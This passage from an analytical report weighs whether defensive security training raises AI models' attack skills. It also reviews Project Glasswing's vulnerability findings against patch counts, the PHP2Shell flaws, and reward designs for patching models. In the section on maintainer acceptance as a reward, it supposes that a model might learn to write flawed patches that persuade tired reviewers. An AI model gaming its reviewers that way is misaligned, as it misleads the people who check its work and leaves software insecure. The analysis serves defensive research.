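Repair training seems to have added 8 points of exploit skill compared with the untrained copy. Ordinary coding practice would have added 6 of those points, so the security content added only 2, along with 17 extra points of repair skill. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute all 8 points to defensive training.

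The best-documented training experiments don't show whether defensive training improves attack skills. The NIST and Grenoble researchers tested their models only on repair, and Xiaomi reported results for each copy of its small model only on the kind of task that copy was trained on. Testing the coding copy on bug triggering would have measured one form of spillover with little extra work.

A somewhat closer test comes from Pahwa and colleagues' reviewer models, which Amazon trained to spot weaknesses hidden in code changes. After training, one model found 23 of 172 published flaws, up from 7. This is clear evidence that defensive practice can make a model better at finding flaws, a skill attackers also need, but it doesn't show whether the model also became better at exploiting them.

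A full test would score discovery, PoV writing, exploit building and network attacks separately, since a single total could hide a large change in one of them. It should allow many attempts, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, because attackers can try many times. It should also give each copy a little attack training at the end, because repair practice might leave a model no better at exploits when tested but able to learn them much faster. That would matter most for models with public weights.

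### Whether to train the shared skills

The main argument for training these skills is that repair depends on them. Omitting them also has a limited effect on attackers, since the Opus 5 results suggest that general progress supplies much of the attack skill anyway. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about cyber skills across the field. If that is right, a developer who leaves out security training gives up some defensive skill for a modest and temporary reduction in risk.

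The argument against is that the shared skills feed directly into the separable ones. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a fraction d of its targets and can turn a fraction e of those flaws into working exploits. Its rate of successful attacks is:

$$\text{success}=d\times e$$

Suppose training on discovery raises d from 40% to 80%. The rate of successful attacks then rises by 3.5 percentage points if e is 8.8%, Opus 4.8's rate in the Firefox test, and by 21 points if e is 52.4%, Opus 5's rate. The Firefox rates wouldn't carry over to other software, but training on discovery would still become more dangerous as exploit skill improves, even if the training doesn't change. A policy that was reasonable for Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 might therefore not be reasonable for a model that can exploit most of what it finds.

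The shared skills don't all carry the same risk, however. A model can practise repair with existing PoVs from OSS-Fuzz, and it can practise secure coding without attacking anything. Both seem worth training, provided the developer tests for attack skill during training. Training a model to write PoVs, as Xiaomi's reward for triggering bugs does, is riskier. Training an exploit agent to defeat patches, as a trainable version of P2Patch might, is riskier still. Testing every finished model as both attacker and defender, as *CyberDual* recommends, would be a sensible minimum for any of these.

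Anthropic's figures leave out half of what a developer would need to make this choice. All five capability tests in the Opus 5 card measure attack, and its section on defensive coding measures how often the safeguards block such work, not how well the model does it. Anthropic has shown in detail how far Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at attack, but not whether what was left out of its training also made it worse at repairing software, or by how much.

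## Whether fixes keep pace with discoveries: Project Glasswing

Leaving cyber tasks out of training seems to have limited the attack skill of Anthropic's public models only briefly. Another approach is to give defenders a strong model before attackers get one, so that they may be able to fix the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them. Anthropic began a large test of this idea on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026).

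### Who got access and what they scanned

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations soon had access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, it had merged Glasswing with its programme for verified defenders and offered three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

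Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals for that work. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, flaws that Microsoft or Cisco fix quietly in their own products don't appear in those totals. Outsiders can therefore judge Glasswing's progress only on open-source software.

### From candidate to patch

A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without this review, often because they asked for them. The maintainers must then confirm the flaw, write a patch and release a new version, which protects only the users who install it.

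Anthropic normally withholds the details of a flaw for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears. Until then, its public ledger shows little more than a hash, a short code computed from those details. Once the details are published, anyone can check whether they produce the same hash. A match proves that Anthropic hasn't altered them, but not that the flaw is real.

The table shows the totals on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The May figures come from Anthropic's first update and from Openwall (2026), a security site that quoted the dashboard at the time.

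| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Nobody counts the last stage, installation. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The rows aren't successive stages of a single process, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had no outside review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of those had been reported. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Around 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported.

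Between the two dates, Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day, Anthropic reported about 21, and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched findings nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

That projection is probably too gloomy. Many of the reports were recent, and the share of reported findings with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%. Some unreviewed reports also describe no real vulnerability and will never need a patch. But Anthropic says that fixing now lags behind finding. In May, it reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

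### Why one count says 217 and another 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was much more critical on 9 November. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, just 15 more than in September. The number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000 over the same period. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of findings reported but not marked as fixed at 4,866. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication.

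The two sides agree on how many findings maintainers received, since 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total. They disagree on how many are fixed. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

The larger figure, 629, is the better estimate of patches. VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE) and found 442 entries that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. A single finding can have several entries, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The rise of 15 is therefore poor evidence that fixing had nearly stopped. Even with 629 patches, seven of every eight reported findings had no patch.

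Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but under that definition they show instead that maintainers received some of the same bugs more than once. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. Its November total was 3,225, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If both figures count the same kind of report, about a third of the nearly 5,000 were repeats or mistakes.

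The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in the summer, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust, but most entries still don't identify the project they concern.

### The work of checking reports

Anthropic says that the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Maintainers wouldn't necessarily want to fix all of the confirmed findings, because they include duplicates and real bugs outside a project's definition of a vulnerability. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) notes that the figure also doesn't cover unreviewed findings.

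Those findings now reach maintainers faster. Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends a project its findings without human review, in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Curl, the download tool that AIxCC used as a target, received 45 reports this way. Of the 34 that VulnCheck examined, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and were still assessing nine. So about three quarters of the decided reports took up time but revealed no vulnerability. Curl is only one project, and a carefully audited one. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, also credits Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that curl fixed in October. But since 26 October, curl has accepted reports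 of low and medium severity only as public issues, because so many were arriving.

Claude also tends to overrate severity. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Inflated ratings are a problem because maintainers use severity to decide what to read first.

KIberblick describes a much smaller AI search for vulnerabilities, run by its author, that checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. Projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. The author is judging his own work, and the flaws may be easier ones, but the result suggests that checking a report before sending it makes a fix more likely.

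### Teams that fix their own code

Anthropic reports that Mozilla's team fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 during its trial of Mythos Preview. An earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth as many. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in one release. These figures show that large teams can fix far more flaws than before, but not that they have fully kept up with discoveries, because Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks don't publish how many known flaws remain unfixed.

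Business customers saw a similar increase with Claude Security, a product that scans code and proposes patches. In three weeks, they used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers patched about three of Glasswing's findings a day. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code at once, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers and a coordinated release.

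Other AI companies also leave the final decision to people. Google DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) reports that its repair agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that human researchers had reviewed every patch before submission. OpenAI's Aardvark, a security agent announced the same month, attaches a proposed patch to each finding for a person to review. Neither company said what share of proposed patches maintainers had accepted.

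Volunteer projects have little of this capacity. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles security reports for PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a team member must read each report and try to reproduce it before it gets a verdict. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, describes an influx of reports and code changes linked to AI. Many involve issues that aren't vulnerabilities but are still worth fixing, so an extra developer joined temporarily to work through them.

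### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, also showed how dangerous the period around a fix can be. They let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of them. If a request ran out of memory at a particular point, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid.

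| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | researchers find the underlying bugs, which seem impossible to exploit and stay unfixed |
| August 2026 | the security company Calif finds the exploitable flaws through an OpenAI programme |
| 17 October | first known attacks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches early because the flaws' identifiers have leaked |
| 23 October | details of another serious PHP flaw become public |
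| 19 November | PHP patches seven critical flaws, one of them an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell |

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to restricted security models, so this was another case of defenders getting strong AI first. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI and the security company Wiz helped verify the findings. The companies then tried to keep them secret until everyone could patch.

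The delay had causes other than the difficulty of writing a patch. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the bug since 2024. According to *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (EconoTimes, 2026), the foundation said that making decisions by consensus and a shortage of specialists had slowed work on one of the flaws for months.

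Secrecy worked fairly well, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to four days before the patches were released. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details of the flaws or found them independently.

After the release, every site owner had to act. A volunteer prepared installable packages (EconoTimes, *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026). The UK government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution while it patched them (Dowling, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, 2026). A public patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

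Arghire describes "mass activity" soon after the patches appeared, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports few signs of widespread damage. Both may be right, since many attempts can lead to few break-ins. Whittaker thinks it helped that the flaws were hard to exploit, and warns that defenders may not be as lucky next time.

The flaw disclosed on 23 October was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November, nearly four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day's release also corrected the incomplete PHP2Shell fix, which had left site owners who updated promptly partly vulnerable for 29 days (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

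### More flaws, and the same share exploited

Researchers recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

If the share of flaws exploited did hold steady at 1.4%, attackers exploited about twice as many as in 2025, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and 1.4% of the 2025 total is under 700. The share should have fallen if defenders had merely been recording harmless flaws that nobody noticed before.

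Glasswing's record looks better on this measure. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. A rate of 1.4% would have meant about six. VulnCheck interprets this as a sign that the flaws aren't very useful to attackers. But early patching would also keep the number low, and some of the flaws have been public for only a short time, so two cases aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

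Meanwhile, AI models are quickly getting better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run.

### Who gains more from AI

Anthropic argues that AI can favour defenders in the long run, and hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Developers can search their own source code for vulnerabilities before releasing it, the most important developers can get strong models early, and one fix protects everyone who uses the software.

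Makers of closed software such as Windows have an advantage because they can read the source code, while attackers usually have only the compiled program. The defenders of PHP or curl lack this advantage, since anyone can read the code. Volunteer projects also lack the staff to respond quickly.

Early access helps only if defenders use it to finish repairs. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By November, seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched 629 of the findings reported to them. Mozilla made good use of its head start, but most of the open-source projects that Anthropic contacted still had fixes to make.

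Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A single patch to the library can protect all of those devices, but each one still has to receive the new version. As the PHP episode showed, that can require many separate decisions.

The opposing argument is that attackers need only one flaw and can use it until the victim updates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that discovery has outpaced the capacity to patch. Anthropic agrees that the interim period is dangerous, because defenders find vulnerabilities quickly but patch them slowly.

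How much a partial clean-up helps depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has n exploitable flaws and an attacker has an independent chance q of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is:

$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

With 20 flaws and a 10% chance for each, P is 88%. Fixing 10 of them lowers it to 65%, and fixing 18 lowers it to 19%. Defenders therefore get most of the benefit from the last fixes, which they may never reach. Mozilla's results show that a well-staffed team can remove hundreds of flaws at once, but the increase in flaws found from one model to the next suggests that a still stronger model may find many more.

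Overall, the figures suggest that defenders have the advantage when they own their code, have staff to repair it and can update their users automatically, and that attackers have it when volunteers maintain the software and thousands of other people have to install each fix. Much of the internet depends on software maintained by volunteers and updated in this way.

### Which delays a better reward could shorten

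The time during which a known flaw remains dangerous has several parts:

$$\text{exposure}=\text{checking}+\text{patching}+\text{release}+\text{installation}$$

Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking the bug report takes another 30 days, coordinating the release 20, and installing the patch 60, for a total of 124 days. A model that writes a perfect patch in one day would save 13 of those days, or about 10%.

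Better training could save more than that if it also made patches easier to trust. A patch should take less time to review if it comes with evidence that it survived variants of the attack and passed thorough functional tests. Trainers could use P2Patch's method to reward resistance to new attacks, which might also prevent some incomplete fixes like PHP's. Rewarding models for triggering bugs could shorten the checking stage, because a working PoV saves the maintainer much of the work of reproducing the flaw.

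A patching reward can't remove the need for people to decide whether a bug falls within a project's definition of a vulnerability, hire specialists, settle disagreements between maintainers, keep bugs secret until release and install updates. A well-trained model could help by preparing patches for old versions or testing an update on a company's systems, but those tasks need their own rewards. A patch also has no effect while its report is unread, and in November maintainers hadn't acknowledged 1,452 of the 5,087 reports.

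### Whether maintainers' acceptance could be the reward

A trainer could reward a model whenever a maintainer merges its patch. A maintainer can see problems that replayed attacks don't reveal, such as a fix that treats only the symptom, breaks behavior promised to users or will be hard to maintain.

However, there are far too few verdicts for training. If each of the 3,635 acknowledgements Glasswing had received counted as a verdict on one attempt, they would last for fewer than four training steps at Xiaomi's rate of about 1,000 security attempts per step. Paid reviewers couldn't easily make up the difference. The AIxCC reviewers spent two person-weeks on 110 patches, and at that pace 1,000 patches would take about 18 person-weeks.

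A merge is also a poor reward for training that compares attempts in a group, since a project normally merges only one patch for a flaw. If a model wrote eight sound patches, and the merged one scored 1 and the others 0, *DeepSeekMath*'s formula would give the merged patch an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the update would discourage the other seven even though they were sound.

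Silence from maintainers creates a similar problem. They may ignore a patch because it is bad, because somebody else has already fixed the flaw, or because they have no time to read it. A trainer would have to treat silence as inconclusive, as P2Patch does when an attack fails to run.

Rewarding patches that maintainers accept can reinforce bad ones too. PHP's maintainers released the incomplete PHP2Shell fix, which would have earned full reward until they corrected it 29 days later. A model might also learn to write flawed patches that persuade a tired reviewer. A trainer could wait several months and withdraw the reward if the project reverted or replaced the patch, but that feedback would arrive long after the model had trained on other tasks.

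A more practical option would be to use maintainers' past decisions to train a judge that ranks patches that have already passed attack and functional tests, much as Xiaomi's grader ranks passing code. New decisions could serve as an occasional held-out test, provided that maintainers had agreed to take part and that there were few enough submissions for them to read.
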